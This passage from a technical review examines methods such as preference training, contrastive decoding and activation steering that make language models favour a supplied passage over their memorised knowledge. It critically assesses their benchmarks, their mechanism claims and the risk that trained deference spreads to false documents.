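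Results on a smaller, expert-labelled part of PubMedQA suggest that the method helps little on questions the experts initially disagreed about. On questions where they agreed immediately, training raised Llama-3-8B from 75.5% to 86.9% and Llama-3.1-8B from 76.8% to 84.6%. On questions where they had to negotiate an answer, Llama-3-8B rose from 48.9% to 51.3% and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 276 negotiated questions, so Llama-3-8B gained six correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B lost four.

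Long and colleagues argue that an ambiguous abstract contains no sentence that settles the question, so the model has nothing useful to copy. That is plausible, but the labels are also less reliable where experts disagreed, which would limit any model's score.

### Does the copying or the final answer do the teaching?

Each chosen answer in the training data combines copied text with an explicit conclusion, the "stamp". To separate their effects, Long and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B with one or the other removed and tested it on ConFiQA every ten steps, using eight random seeds. The model had to reason before naming an option.

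Without the extractive candidates, scores were lower on all three question sets. Without the stamps, they dropped much further, often close to the untrained model's. On single-hop questions, the model trained without stamps frequently mentioned the right name in its reasoning but didn't give it as its answer.

This evidence suggests that the model learns more from the final answer than from the copying. Quoting the passage doesn't by itself get the model to choose the passage's answer. The contribution of copying is also less certain than the first result suggests, because removing the extractive candidates changes the dataset in other ways. Under the published algorithm, only extractive candidates can be marked *wrong*. Without them, the dataset has no pairs that contrast a right final answer with a wrong one, and it has at most two pairs per question instead of five. Either change could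 lower the scores even if copying were useless.

An obvious control is missing, which is to train on the same 365 questions with the bare correct option as the chosen answer, a bare wrong option as the rejected one, and no quoted text. If that worked nearly as well, most of the process for producing and filtering candidates would be unnecessary.

The trained model copies more from the passage. When Llama-3-8B reasons step by step, its median copy coverage rises from 0.55 with the prompt to 0.84 after training. But training with Context-DPO, whose chosen answers are short template sentences, also raises coverage, to 0.63. Some of the extra copying may therefore result from trusting the passage rather than cause that trust.

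The model learned quickly and was near its best on the two harder ConFiQA sets after about 50 steps, or roughly 800 pairs if each step used 16. SSFO also got most of its improvement from a few hundred pairs. The model can presumably read the passage already and only has to learn which source to answer from. If so, methods that involve no training might achieve the same thing.

### Changing the prompt

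The easiest alternative to training is a better prompt. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the passage as a person's statement and asks for that person's opinion. For the museum, the prompt would read: Bob said, "From March the museum is closed on Tuesdays." On which day is the museum closed, in Bob's opinion? A model can answer a factual question from memory, but it can find Bob's opinion only in the prompt.

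They also put worked examples before the question, some with true passages and some with counterfactual ones. The table shows memory reliance for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on questions with swapped names. Memory reliance is the number of memorised answers divided by the total number of memorised and passage answers.

| Prompt | No examples | True examples | Counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 |
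| "Based on the given text" | 16.6 | 41.0 | 4.9 |
| Opinion | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Opinion and instruction | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

True examples made the problem worse, probably because the model can answer all of them correctly from memory. Counterfactual examples, which are in effect Context-DPO's training data placed in the prompt, nearly eliminated the problem.

Long and colleagues compare CopyPasteLLM with a plain instruction prompt, but stronger prompts exist. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B on single-hop ConFiQA questions, a prompt like "based on the given text" raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 26.2% to 47.3%, and the opinion prompt with an instruction raised it to 66.2%. On multi-conflict questions, even the better prompt reached only 11.6%. On real conflicts, where the passage was right and the model's belief was wrong, it lowered the share of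 correct answers from 63.4% to 55.6%, averaged over six datasets. Prompting can suppress the memorised answer without getting the model to give the passage's answer.

### Changing how the model picks its words

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, left both the prompt and the model alone and changed the decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. In their *context-aware decoding*, the model predicts each token twice. A token $y$ has the probability $p_{\text{with}}(y)$ when the model sees the context and $p_{\text{without}}(y)$ when it sees only the question. Tokens that the context made more likely then get a boost:

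$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{with}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(y)}{p_{\text{without}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ for knowledge conflicts. With invented probabilities for the museum, it works like this:

| Answer | Without the leaflet | With the leaflet | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 95% | 60% | 11% |
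| Tuesday | 5% | 40% | 89% |

The leaflet alone makes "Tuesday" eight times more likely, though still not the likelier answer, and the formula raises its probability further because of that increase. The formula has the same form as the exact solution behind direct preference optimisation, applied one token at a time, with a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio as the reward. Decoding this way means running the model twice for every token, whereas training requires extra computation only once.

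On questions with swapped names, the method raised the original LLaMA-30B from 9.6% to 37.7%. The instruction-tuned 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 started at 73.0% and gained only four points, but lost three on unaltered passages.

That loss occurs when the model already gives the right answer a high probability without the passage. Adding the passage then barely raises that probability, so the formula scores some other token higher. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives an example in which the passage lists Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice in the film *I Love You, Man*. Asked who plays Zooey, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly under ordinary decoding but answered "Zooey Rice" under context-aware decoding.

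Their remedy, published in November 2026, is *factorized contrastive decoding*. They noticed that dropping the passage from the prompt changes two things at once, the evidence and the instruction to use it. So they contrast the full prompt with two altered versions. In one, the instruction tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. In the other, the instruction stays and the passage comes from a different question. Let $\ell$ be a token's log-probability under the full prompt. Let $g_D$ be the amount by which it falls when the instruction (directive) is replaced, and $g_E$ the amount by which it falls when the evidence is replaced. The token's score is then

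$$s=\ell+\gamma_D\,g_D+\gamma_E\,g_E$$

They set $\gamma_D=1$ and $\gamma_E=0.5$, which gives more weight to the instruction. Changing the evidence moves the model's predictions far more than changing the instruction does, but it does so whether or not the evidence conflicts with the model's memory. The effect of changing the instruction drops by 59% when the two agree, so amplifying that effect does little to answers that were already right.

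The table shows averages over six models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Decoding | False passages | Ordinary passages | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.3 | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| Context-aware | 68.1 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
| Factorized | 67.4 | 75.5 | 70.3 |

Factorized decoding does slightly worse on false passages, but on ordinary passages it turns only 3.7% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 7.1% for context-aware decoding. It takes about three times as long as ordinary decoding. Lee and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions and questions with answers of a few words, so its effect on long answers is unknown.

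Long answers are the purpose of a third decoding method. Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, wanted a model to reproduce the exact wording of legal documents. Their method compares the model's internal state at each step with its states while reading the context, and finds the places that match best. The tokens that came next in those places form a copying distribution $p_{\text{copy}}$, which the method mixes with the model's own, $p_\theta$:

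$$p=\lambda_t\,p_\theta+(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{copy}},\qquad \lambda_t=\exp\!\left(-\frac{H_t}{\log|V|}\right)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The model copies more when it is less certain.

This is a poor fit for knowledge conflicts, in which the model is often confident and wrong. A model that is certain of its next token has $\lambda_t=1$ and copies nothing. Even a model split evenly between two tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, has $\lambda_t\approx0.94$. Accordingly, CoCoLex scored close to the plain prompt on FaithEval in Long and colleagues' tests, at 69.2% against 67.1%. Copying from a passage also can't help much when the answer is a single letter.

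In one test where Llama-3-8B could write freely, CoCoLex copied long stretches of the passage almost verbatim and usually missed the answer. This is hard to explain given the small weight its formula gives to copying, so the settings may be partly responsible. On legal texts, Santosh and colleagues report that CoCoLex is more faithful than context-aware decoding, especially in long answers.

### Changing the model in other ways

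Huang and colleagues' ParamMute intervenes inside the model. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, whose units add stored patterns to the model's internal representation of the text. Earlier research suggests that these networks hold much of a model's factual memory. Huang and colleagues measured what share of the units in each layer was active while Llama-3-8B produced answers. They picked the eight of its 32 layers where this share rose most when the answer contradicted the passage, and set the units' output in those layers to zero.

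They then fine-tuned the weakened model with two losses. One is ordinary supervised training on the correct answer. The other requires the correct answer $y^*$ to be more probable with the context than without it, by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\big[\gamma-\log P(y^*\mid q,c)+\log P(y^*\mid q)\big]_+$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the context, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. This loss compares the same answer under two prompts, rather than two answers to the same prompt as a preference pair does.

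Their main test set, CoFaithfulQA, contains naturally occurring conflicts. They asked a model each question repeatedly without a passage, then kept the questions where it consistently gave the same answer and that answer contradicted an accurate passage. The table gives averages over the test set's six component datasets.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Gives the passage's answer | Gives the memorised answer |
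|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| ParamMute (both) | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 |

Fine-tuning alone achieves nearly all of the gain from combining it with suppression, and suppression alone achieves most of it. Suppressing eight layers is therefore a real alternative to training but adds little on top of it. Preference pairs again showed no clear advantage, as Context-DPO gained two points over the untrained model and did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning. All the gains are much smaller than on counterfactual passages, so results on those passages exaggerate how much these methods would help where documents are accurate. Long and colleagues didn't test CopyPasteLLM on this dataset.

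Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the better ones. For their method, Canoe, GPT-4o wrote passages and questions for 10,000 items built from Wikidata facts. Some passages state the answer plainly and some require several steps. Others come mixed with irrelevant passages or are counterfactual. The model writes its reasoning, then a long answer, then a short one, and can earn three points:

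1. one if the short answer exactly matches the expected answer;
2. one if the model can still find the expected answer when the long answer *replaces* the passage;
3. one if the output has the required format.

The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The model's own failures serve as the rejected answers, so no one has to write them.

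The second point is meant to stop the model from copying a phrase out of the passage whatever the task, which it learned to do when Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers. Asked to summarise an article about comedy clubs, it replied "Comedy clubs." With all three rewards, Llama-3-8B rose from 52.0% to 74.6% on FaithEval and from 58.2% to 80.9% on ConFiQA. The faithfulness of its news summaries rose from 64.2% to 74.4%, whereas Context-DPO raised it by only one percentage point.

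### How large is the lead?

The next table shows Long and colleagues' comparison for Llama-3-8B, with the three parts of ConFiQA averaged.

| Method | Training items | FaithEval, accuracy | FaithEval, hit rate | ConFiQA, accuracy | ConFiQA, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | 67.1 | 34.2 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| CoCoLex | None | 69.2 | 17.9 | 46.2 | 22.6 |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5 | 22.5 | 77.1 | 74.9 |
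| Canoe | 10,000 | 71.4 | 34.0 | 65.1 | 83.6 |
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2 | 36.7 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| CopyPasteLLM | 365 | 92.8 | 37.2 | 83.8 | 85.3 |

The main result is CopyPasteLLM's 12.6-point lead over Context-DPO in FaithEval accuracy, but 241 of CopyPasteLLM's 365 training questions come from FaithEval. Long and colleagues tested it only on the other 759 questions, but it had still been trained on the same kind of science question with the same style of invented evidence. Context-DPO's training data gives it an even greater advantage on ConFiQA, because Bi and colleagues built its pairs from that dataset. Long and colleagues mark its ConFiQA scores as results on training data.

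A fairer comparison tests each method on the dataset that favours the other. On ConFiQA, CopyPasteLLM improves on the prompt by 36 points, which is 86% of the improvement Context-DPO gets from training on that dataset. On FaithEval, Context-DPO improves on the prompt by 13 points, about half of CopyPasteLLM's improvement. By this measure, CopyPasteLLM generalises better, and it does so from far fewer questions. This result, rather than the headline figure, is the strongest argument for the method.

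Against rivals that also didn't train on ConFiQA, the lead is smaller than FaithEval suggests. CopyPasteLLM beats ParamMute by 24 points on FaithEval but by 7 on ConFiQA. It beats Canoe by 19 points in ConFiQA accuracy, but Canoe's training teaches a model to reason before it answers, and the accuracy test forbids that. When both can reason, as in the hit rate, the lead is under 2 points. (Canoe's synthetic questions do resemble ConFiQA's, since both start from Wikidata.)

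Long and colleagues report the largest published margin, 24.5 points over the runner-up, CoCoLex, on Llama-3.1-8B, but their comparison included no other trained method. They also left out context-aware decoding, which needs no training and raised average FaithEval accuracy from 63.6% to 73.7% in Lee and colleagues' tests.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking. Long and colleagues put Context-DPO nine points ahead of Canoe on FaithEval. Si and colleagues, who scored responses by searching for keywords, gave Canoe 74.6% and Context-DPO 37.5%. The two teams' scores for Canoe are roughly the same, but their scores for Context-DPO differ by 43 points. A 12-point lead over Context-DPO on this benchmark doesn't mean much until someone scores all the methods in the same few ways.

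DeepSeek-V3 helped produce the training pairs, so they may contain better evidence than a small model would have selected. Long and colleagues could have checked this by having Llama-3.1-8B write its own candidates. In their earlier comparison, Llama's CP-Refine answers were practically as faithful as DeepSeek-V3's, so the large model may not be necessary.

Other teams have confirmed that preference training can work. In *REFO*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran Context-DPO on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and all three trained models beat their untrained versions on every part of ConFiQA. Their own method starts with pairs like SSFO's, in which the model's answer with the passage is preferred to its answer without it. It then adds pairs in which the current model's answer is preferred to an earlier version's, if a faithfulness scorer rates the current answer clearly higher.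 Each round uses 1,000 ordinary search questions and no false passages.

On questions with swapped names, REFO raised Llama-3-8B's score from 73.5% to 90.1%, compared with 82.8% for Context-DPO. On ConFiQA, REFO beat Context-DPO by two to four points with Llama-3-8B but trailed it on two of the three parts with Qwen2.5-7B. DeCoRe, a decoding method that needs no training, scored 58.7% on the multi-conflict questions with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 47.0% for Context-DPO and 43.2% for REFO.

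No one seems to have independently replicated CopyPasteLLM's results yet. Wang and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, and Lee and colleagues tested no trained models.

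## What changes inside the model?

Preference training could make a model follow the museum's leaflet in two ways. It could strengthen the model's use of the text, or it could weaken the model's own belief that the museum closes on Mondays. The answers alone can't settle which, because a model's output depends only on differences. The model gives each candidate token a score $s$, and the ratio of two probabilities is

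$$\frac{P(\text{Tuesday})}{P(\text{Monday})}=e^{\,s_{\text{Tuesday}}-s_{\text{Monday}}}$$

Suppose Tuesday has a probability of 40% and Monday 60%, with no other candidates. Adding 2 to Tuesday's score or subtracting 2 from Monday's raises Tuesday's probability to 83%.

One way to test whether training erased the belief is to ask the question without the leaflet. If the belief were gone, the model would no longer answer "Monday". Bi and colleagues found some evidence against erasure using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Context-DPO moved Llama-3-8B's accuracy there from 40.8% to 41.4% and Mistral-7B's from 54.7% to 52.7%. So the beliefs mostly seem to survive, and training changes how much the model relies on them when it has a passage. This evidence is indirect, though, because TruthfulQA doesn't test the database facts that the training pairs contradicted. Asking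 the trained model which continent Kyiv is in, with no passage, would be a more direct test.

### Which words become more probable?

Bi and colleagues used *knowledge token capturing* to examine the probabilities behind the answers. Most tokens in an answer don't indicate whether it came from the context or the model's memory. If the context's answer is "United States" and the remembered one is "United Kingdom", the word "United" fits both, and only the next token distinguishes them.

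A program therefore goes through the model's answer one position at a time, reading the possible tokens from most to least probable. If it first finds a token that both answers share, it moves to the next position. If it first finds a token that belongs only to the context's answer, it records that token's probability, which gives one number per question.

This analysis covered 2,000 questions, each with a one-line false instruction such as "Nissan is located in the country of China". After Context-DPO, the average value for the context's token was 16.8 to 21.0 points higher, depending on the model, and the token was more often at the top of the list.

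This fits the improved accuracy on such instructions, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the loss rewards making the context's answer more probable relative to the remembered one. The program also records only the context's tokens, so it can't show whether the extra probability came from the remembered answer or from everything else.

### Following a whole chain of reasoning

Long and colleagues extended the method to record both sources, and to do so throughout a model's step-by-step reasoning. Their version, *Context-Parameter Copying Capturing*, runs the model twice on each question, with the passage and without it. The answer without the passage serves as a list of words that stand for parametric knowledge. The rest of the procedure works on the answer with the passage:

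1. Find the wording that the passage and the no-passage answer have in common.
2. At each position, take the few most probable tokens and read down the list, skipping function words such as "the".
3. If the next token belongs to the common wording, give up on this position, since the token could have come from either source.
4. If the token occurs in the passage, record it as contextual. If it occurs in the no-passage answer, record it as parametric. In both cases, store its probability and the model's hidden state, then go to the next position.

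The hidden state is the list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3-8B) from which the model computes the probability of every possible next token.

On all three question sets, both the trained and untrained models used contextual tokens more than parametric ones. The trained model, CopyPasteLLM, used contextual tokens more than the untrained model did and parametric tokens less, and its use of the context peaked earlier in the answer.

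Long and colleagues projected the hidden states onto a plane with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. In the untrained models, the contextual and parametric states overlapped. After training, they formed fairly separate clouds. The parametric cloud had moved, while the contextual cloud stayed almost where it was. They conclude that training works by suppressing parametric knowledge rather than by enhancing knowledge from the context.

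That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Their own probabilities fit it poorly, since contextual tokens gained as well. The measure they use also mixes two things:

$$\text{power}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i^{\,2}\Big)\sqrt{n}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the recorded value for question $i$ at a given position, and $n$ is the number of questions with a recorded token of that kind at that position. If every value is 0.5, the power is 250 with 100 questions and 88 with 50. A fall in parametric power may therefore mean only that the program recorded fewer parametric tokens.

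The program would record fewer parametric tokens even without any suppression, because it records at most one token per position. Suppose the model is about to name the closing day, with "Mondays" at 50% and "Tuesdays" at 45%. The program records "Mondays" as parametric and stops. If training raises "Tuesdays" to 52%, at the expense of unrelated words or of "Mondays", the program records "Tuesdays" as contextual and never reaches "Mondays". A small shift that swaps the top two words therefore adds one token to the contextual count and removes one from the parametric count.

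The earlier peak also has a mundane explanation. Long and colleagues kept only questions on which CopyPasteLLM's answer was at most as long as the untrained model's, and the program counts each word only once per answer. A model that writes less and starts by quoting will run out of uncounted passage words sooner.

UMAP distorts larger distances, so the gap between the clouds on the plane does not measure the gap in the original 4,096 dimensions, which Long and colleagues do not report. The points themselves are also a problem, because both kinds of hidden state come from the run *with* the passage, and a position has only one hidden state, whichever token the program records there. A "parametric" state is thus the model's state at a moment when a word from the no-passage answer happened to be the first eligible one. Since the program skips words it has already counted, it may even record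 "Mondays" where the model is about to write "Tuesdays" for the second time.

The trained model also generates different text, so its parametric tokens appear at different positions. This could shift the cloud of projected states without any change in how the model represents its stored knowledge. Feeding both models identical text and comparing their states at the same positions would remove that difference. The projections justify running this test, but they are weak evidence that training changed the model's representations.

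### Arguments from attention and entropy

Long and colleagues add two theoretical arguments for why copying should produce trust. The first concerns attention, the operation by which a model gathers information from earlier tokens. They split the result of attention at step $t$ into two sums:

$$h_t=\underbrace{\sum_{j\in C}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j}_{\text{"contextual"}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k\in y_{<t}}\alpha_{t,k}\,v_k}_{\text{"parametric"}}$$

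The first sum runs over the context $C$ and the second over the text the model has already written, $y_{<t}$. Each $v$ is the information a token carries, and each $\alpha$ is its weight. Long and colleagues argue that copying shifts weight from the second sum to the first. They point to induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever came next more likely. Once a model has copied "the museum is closed on", an induction head can find those words in the leaflet and make "Tuesdays" more likely.

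Induction heads are well established, and they probably do help a model continue a quotation it has begun. The label on the second sum is less well supported, because text the model has already written need not come from memory. CopyPasteLLM's reasoning consists mostly of words from the passage, so by this definition a model that attends to its own accurate quotation counts as relying on parametric knowledge.

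The label also fails when a model must reply with a single letter. The model has written nothing yet, so the second sum is empty, but the untrained models still often chose the remembered option in that test. Parametric knowledge is in the model's weights, and it can enter through parts that the formula omits, such as the feed-forward networks that ParamMute suppresses. Long and colleagues did not measure attention weights and list doing so as future work.

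The second argument is that copying must lower entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, and so leave less room for hallucination. A model that copies puts nearly all its probability on words from the context, a much smaller set than the full vocabulary. But this assumes that training has already concentrated probability on the context's words, which is what the argument is supposed to explain.

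The mathematical step doesn't hold in general either. A model that gives "Mondays" 95% and "Tuesdays" 5% has an entropy of 0.29 bits. A faithful model that splits its probability evenly between "Tuesday" and "Tuesdays", both of which are in the leaflet, is more uncertain, with an entropy of 1 bit. Lowering entropy also wouldn't correct a model that is already certain of a wrong answer.

### When both answers become less likely

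The preference loss rewards only the gap between the two answers, so both, including the chosen one, can become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named and studied this effect, the *likelihood displacement* mentioned earlier. With $\beta=0.3$, the two rows below have exactly the same loss.

| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Gap | Loss | Chosen answer becomes | Rejected answer becomes |
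|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.20 | 7 times more likely | 20 times less likely |
| −5 | −10 | 5 | 0.20 | 148 times less likely | 22,000 times less likely |

In the second row, the lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair. If the chosen answer is "The museum is closed on Tuesdays", the probability might go to "It's shut on Tuesdays", a harmless shift that Razin and colleagues call *benign*. They call the shift *catastrophic* if the probability goes to something much worse, such as "The museum is open every day".

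A drop of 5 in log-probability over a 100-token answer makes each token only about 5% less likely on average, and the model may just be wording the same content differently.

Preference training can shift probability towards answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one, even in tiny experiments. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement, asked for one word of agreement or disagreement, and trained on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, so training had pushed down one refusal in favour of another, and some of the probability had moved to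 compliant answers.

Their theory traces the problem to pairs whose answers look alike to the model. They add up the hidden states over each answer, giving $H_w$ for the chosen one and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and compute a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is larger when the two sums point the same way, and the second corrects for the size of the chosen answer's sum. Pairs with higher scores produced more displacement. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate no longer collapsed.

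This matters for pairs built from documents, because their builders often make the two answers similar on purpose. Context-DPO's answers share a sentence template, and many of CopyPasteLLM's pairs set one collection of quotations against another. Similar wording doesn't show that displacement happened, since Razin and colleagues found that edit distance predicted it poorly. The falling training loss that Bi and colleagues report doesn't show it either, because the loss would look the same in both rows of the table. Checking for displacement would require tracking the probability of the chosen answers.

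### Is the displacement benign here?

In SSFO, the model writes the chosen answer with the passage and the rejected answer without it. Tang and colleagues found that both answers became less probable during training. They argue that this is benign and even useful, because the probability moves to tokens that agree with the context.

Their argument starts from a result of Razin and colleagues about the vectors with which a model scores tokens. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $W_z$, and its score is high when this vector points the same way as the hidden state. For a pair of one-token answers, a third token gains or loses log-probability at a rate that depends on

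$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

Tang and colleagues reason that tokens from the context gain the most because they should align with the chosen answer's vector and not with the rejected one's. Tokens from memory align with the rejected answer's vector, and irrelevant tokens align with neither.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows where this can fail. Let "Tuesday" be $(3,1)$ and "Monday" $(3,-1)$, where the large first number reflects that both are days of the week. The difference is $(0,2)$, so what the two words share cancels out. A variant such as "Tues", also at $(3,1)$, gets a push of 2, while an unrelated word at $(0,2)$ gets a push of 4. This may not matter if the unrelated word starts from a tiny probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that faithful words gain the most. The more alike the competing answers are, the more of their shared meaning cancels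 out, and in knowledge conflicts they are usually of the same type.

The original theorem is also narrower than Tang and colleagues' use of it. It covers one prompt with two one-token answers and excludes those two tokens. It holds only up to a constant that is the same for all other tokens, so it ranks them without showing which ones rise in probability. SSFO's answers are several sentences long, and Razin and colleagues say that for longer answers it is hard to describe in general where the probability goes. A token's vector also doesn't depend on whether the token is in the passage, so "Tuesday" has the same vector whether it is the leaflet's answer or the remembered one.

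The experimental evidence is better. Tang and colleagues compared the model before and after training on MemoTrap, where the prompt includes an instruction to end a proverb with an unfamiliar word. On average, the requested word ("right") became more probable and the familiar one ("yourself") less probable, while the rest of the vocabulary hardly changed. The two changes had a correlation of −0.58. This correlation proves little because the two words compete for the same probability, but the average changes are in the direction expected under benign displacement.

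Still, this measures only one word in a proverb and doesn't show where the probability lost by the long training answers went. SSFO's higher faithfulness scores on several datasets make a catastrophic outcome unlikely, so "benign" seems a fair description of its result. But the vector argument doesn't establish that training on documents is benign in general.

### A single direction between memory and context

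All this evidence compares models before and after training. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead changed the internal state of models directly, without training them. They looked for a direction in the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer reads and adds to.

They gave a model the same question with and without a false statement in front of it, for instance with "The capital of France is Lyon". They used questions that the model answered correctly alone but wrongly after the statement. At each layer, they averaged the model's state at the last token of the prompt, then picked the layer where the averages for the two kinds of prompt pointed in the most different directions. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 10 of 32. The difference between the averages at that layer is the steering direction $v$:

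$$v=\bar h_{\text{question alone}}-\bar h_{\text{with false statement}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ should push the model towards its memory, and adding a negative multiple should push it towards the context. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. Lou and colleagues derived the direction from NQ-Swap alone and used it on the other four datasets without refitting.

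| Test | Memory answer, unsteered | Memory answer, steered to memory | Context answer, unsteered | Context answer, steered to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| ParaConflict | 15.8 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| MemoTrap | 66.7 | 75.4 | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| CounterFact | 35.7 | 38.9 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

Steering along this direction can push the model toward the context or toward its prior beliefs on every dataset, though the effect is very small on CounterFact, which uses single false sentences. It also shifted answers on NQ-Swap in the three other model families tested. Intervening on the model's internal state changed its answers, which is causal evidence that a UMAP plot can't provide.

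It suggests that models have something like a shared control over the balance between memory and context. If so, preference training may only need to adjust that control. This would help explain why a few hundred pairs are enough, and why SSFO's English pairs improved answers in Spanish and Chinese. It would also mean that strengthening the influence of context and weakening that of memory are partly the same change.

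Much of what the direction encodes may be whether *any* text precedes the question. Lou and colleagues built two control directions, one from passages that agreed with the model and one from irrelevant passages. Both were close to the original, with cosine similarities of about 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. On ParaConflict, the direction from irrelevant passages produced about four-fifths of the shift towards memory. The original direction still had the largest effect on all four datasets in this comparison, so the conflict does add something.

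Steering also lowers accuracy on questions that the model had answered perfectly without a conflicting passage. Pushing the model towards the context lowered accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%, and pushing it towards its own memory lowered accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%. If steering changed only which source the model trusts, pushing it towards its memory shouldn't have lowered accuracy on these questions.

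Lou and colleagues then tried the same direction on harder tasks. On RGB, a set of 100 questions with false retrieved passages, Llama-3.1-8B's score for following the passage rose from 62% to 82%. On six tasks involving ordinary web passages, long conversations or formatting rules, its scores rose by between 0.4 and 4.7 points. They take these gains as evidence of a general preference for external information. But their analysis of individual corrected answers on these tasks uses positive values of $\alpha$, which they define as pushing towards memory. Unless they reversed the sign for these tasks, greater trust in the context is unlikely to explain those corrections.

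They also didn't fine-tune any models, so the study doesn't show that preference training moves a model along this direction. Researchers could test this directly by giving a trained and an untrained model the same prompts and measuring how far training had shifted the hidden states along $v$. They could then undo that shift in the trained model and see whether it went back to answering "Monday".

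## When does trusting the context do harm?

If the museum's leaflet gives its closing day as Thursday instead of Tuesday, a model trained to trust the leaflet will repeat the error, and people who visit on a Tuesday will find the museum closed. The preference training described so far makes this more likely. Context-DPO always rewards repeating a falsehood over telling the truth. Most of CopyPasteLLM's training questions also have a false gold answer, and its judge had instructions not to doubt the context.

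Nothing in these pairs distinguishes a passage that a researcher falsified for an experiment from one that is wrong because someone made a mistake or lied. A model that learned to make an exception for false passages would do badly in training. Some of the learned trust will therefore probably carry over to misleading documents in real use. Data of this kind is also becoming easier to get. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 questions whose passages contain a swapped name, for training models to prefer the context to what they remember.

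### Which of the two is more likely to be right?

The natural defence of such training is that documents are mostly accurate and often more recent than the model's memory. That is true of documents in general, but the training matters only when the passage and the model disagree, and a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose that 98% of passages are correct, that a model is right about a share $m$ of facts of some kind, and that the two make errors independently. If exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the passage is

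$$p=\frac{0.98\,(1-m)}{0.98\,(1-m)+0.02\,m}$$

A model that follows the passage in a share $f$ of these disagreements is right in $pf+(1-p)(1-f)$ of them. The table compares a model that follows the passage half the time with one that follows it 90% of the time after training.

| Model's accuracy without a passage | Passage is the correct one | Right, following 50% | Right, following 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
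| 60% | 97% | 50% | 88% |
| 98% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99.5% | 20% | 50% | 26% |

The first row resembles questions about museum opening hours, where more trust clearly helps. The last row resembles questions about the capital of France, where a passage that contradicts the model's answer is probably wrong, even though 98% of passages are right. Context-DPO's pairs are about facts that models recall well, so they teach deference where it is least justified, in the hope that it will spread to facts where it is justified. Someone who wants to mislead a model can also choose what the passage claims, so real errors aren't random.

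In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a real model. They asked each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with a false one. In one set, RedditQA, the false passages were real Reddit posts containing factual mistakes. Another set came from ClashEval (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a benchmark that pairs questions from several domains with correct and altered passages. The figures are GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, measured against the truth rather than the passage.

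| Question set | No passage | Correct passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 84.1 | 94.9 | 12.5 |
| ClashEval | 39.0 | 84.7 | 24.7 |

On RedditQA, where the model could answer most questions without a passage, a correct passage raised its score by 11 points and a false one lowered it by 72. On ClashEval, where it could answer a much smaller share unaided, a correct passage raised its score by 46 points and a false one lowered it by 14.

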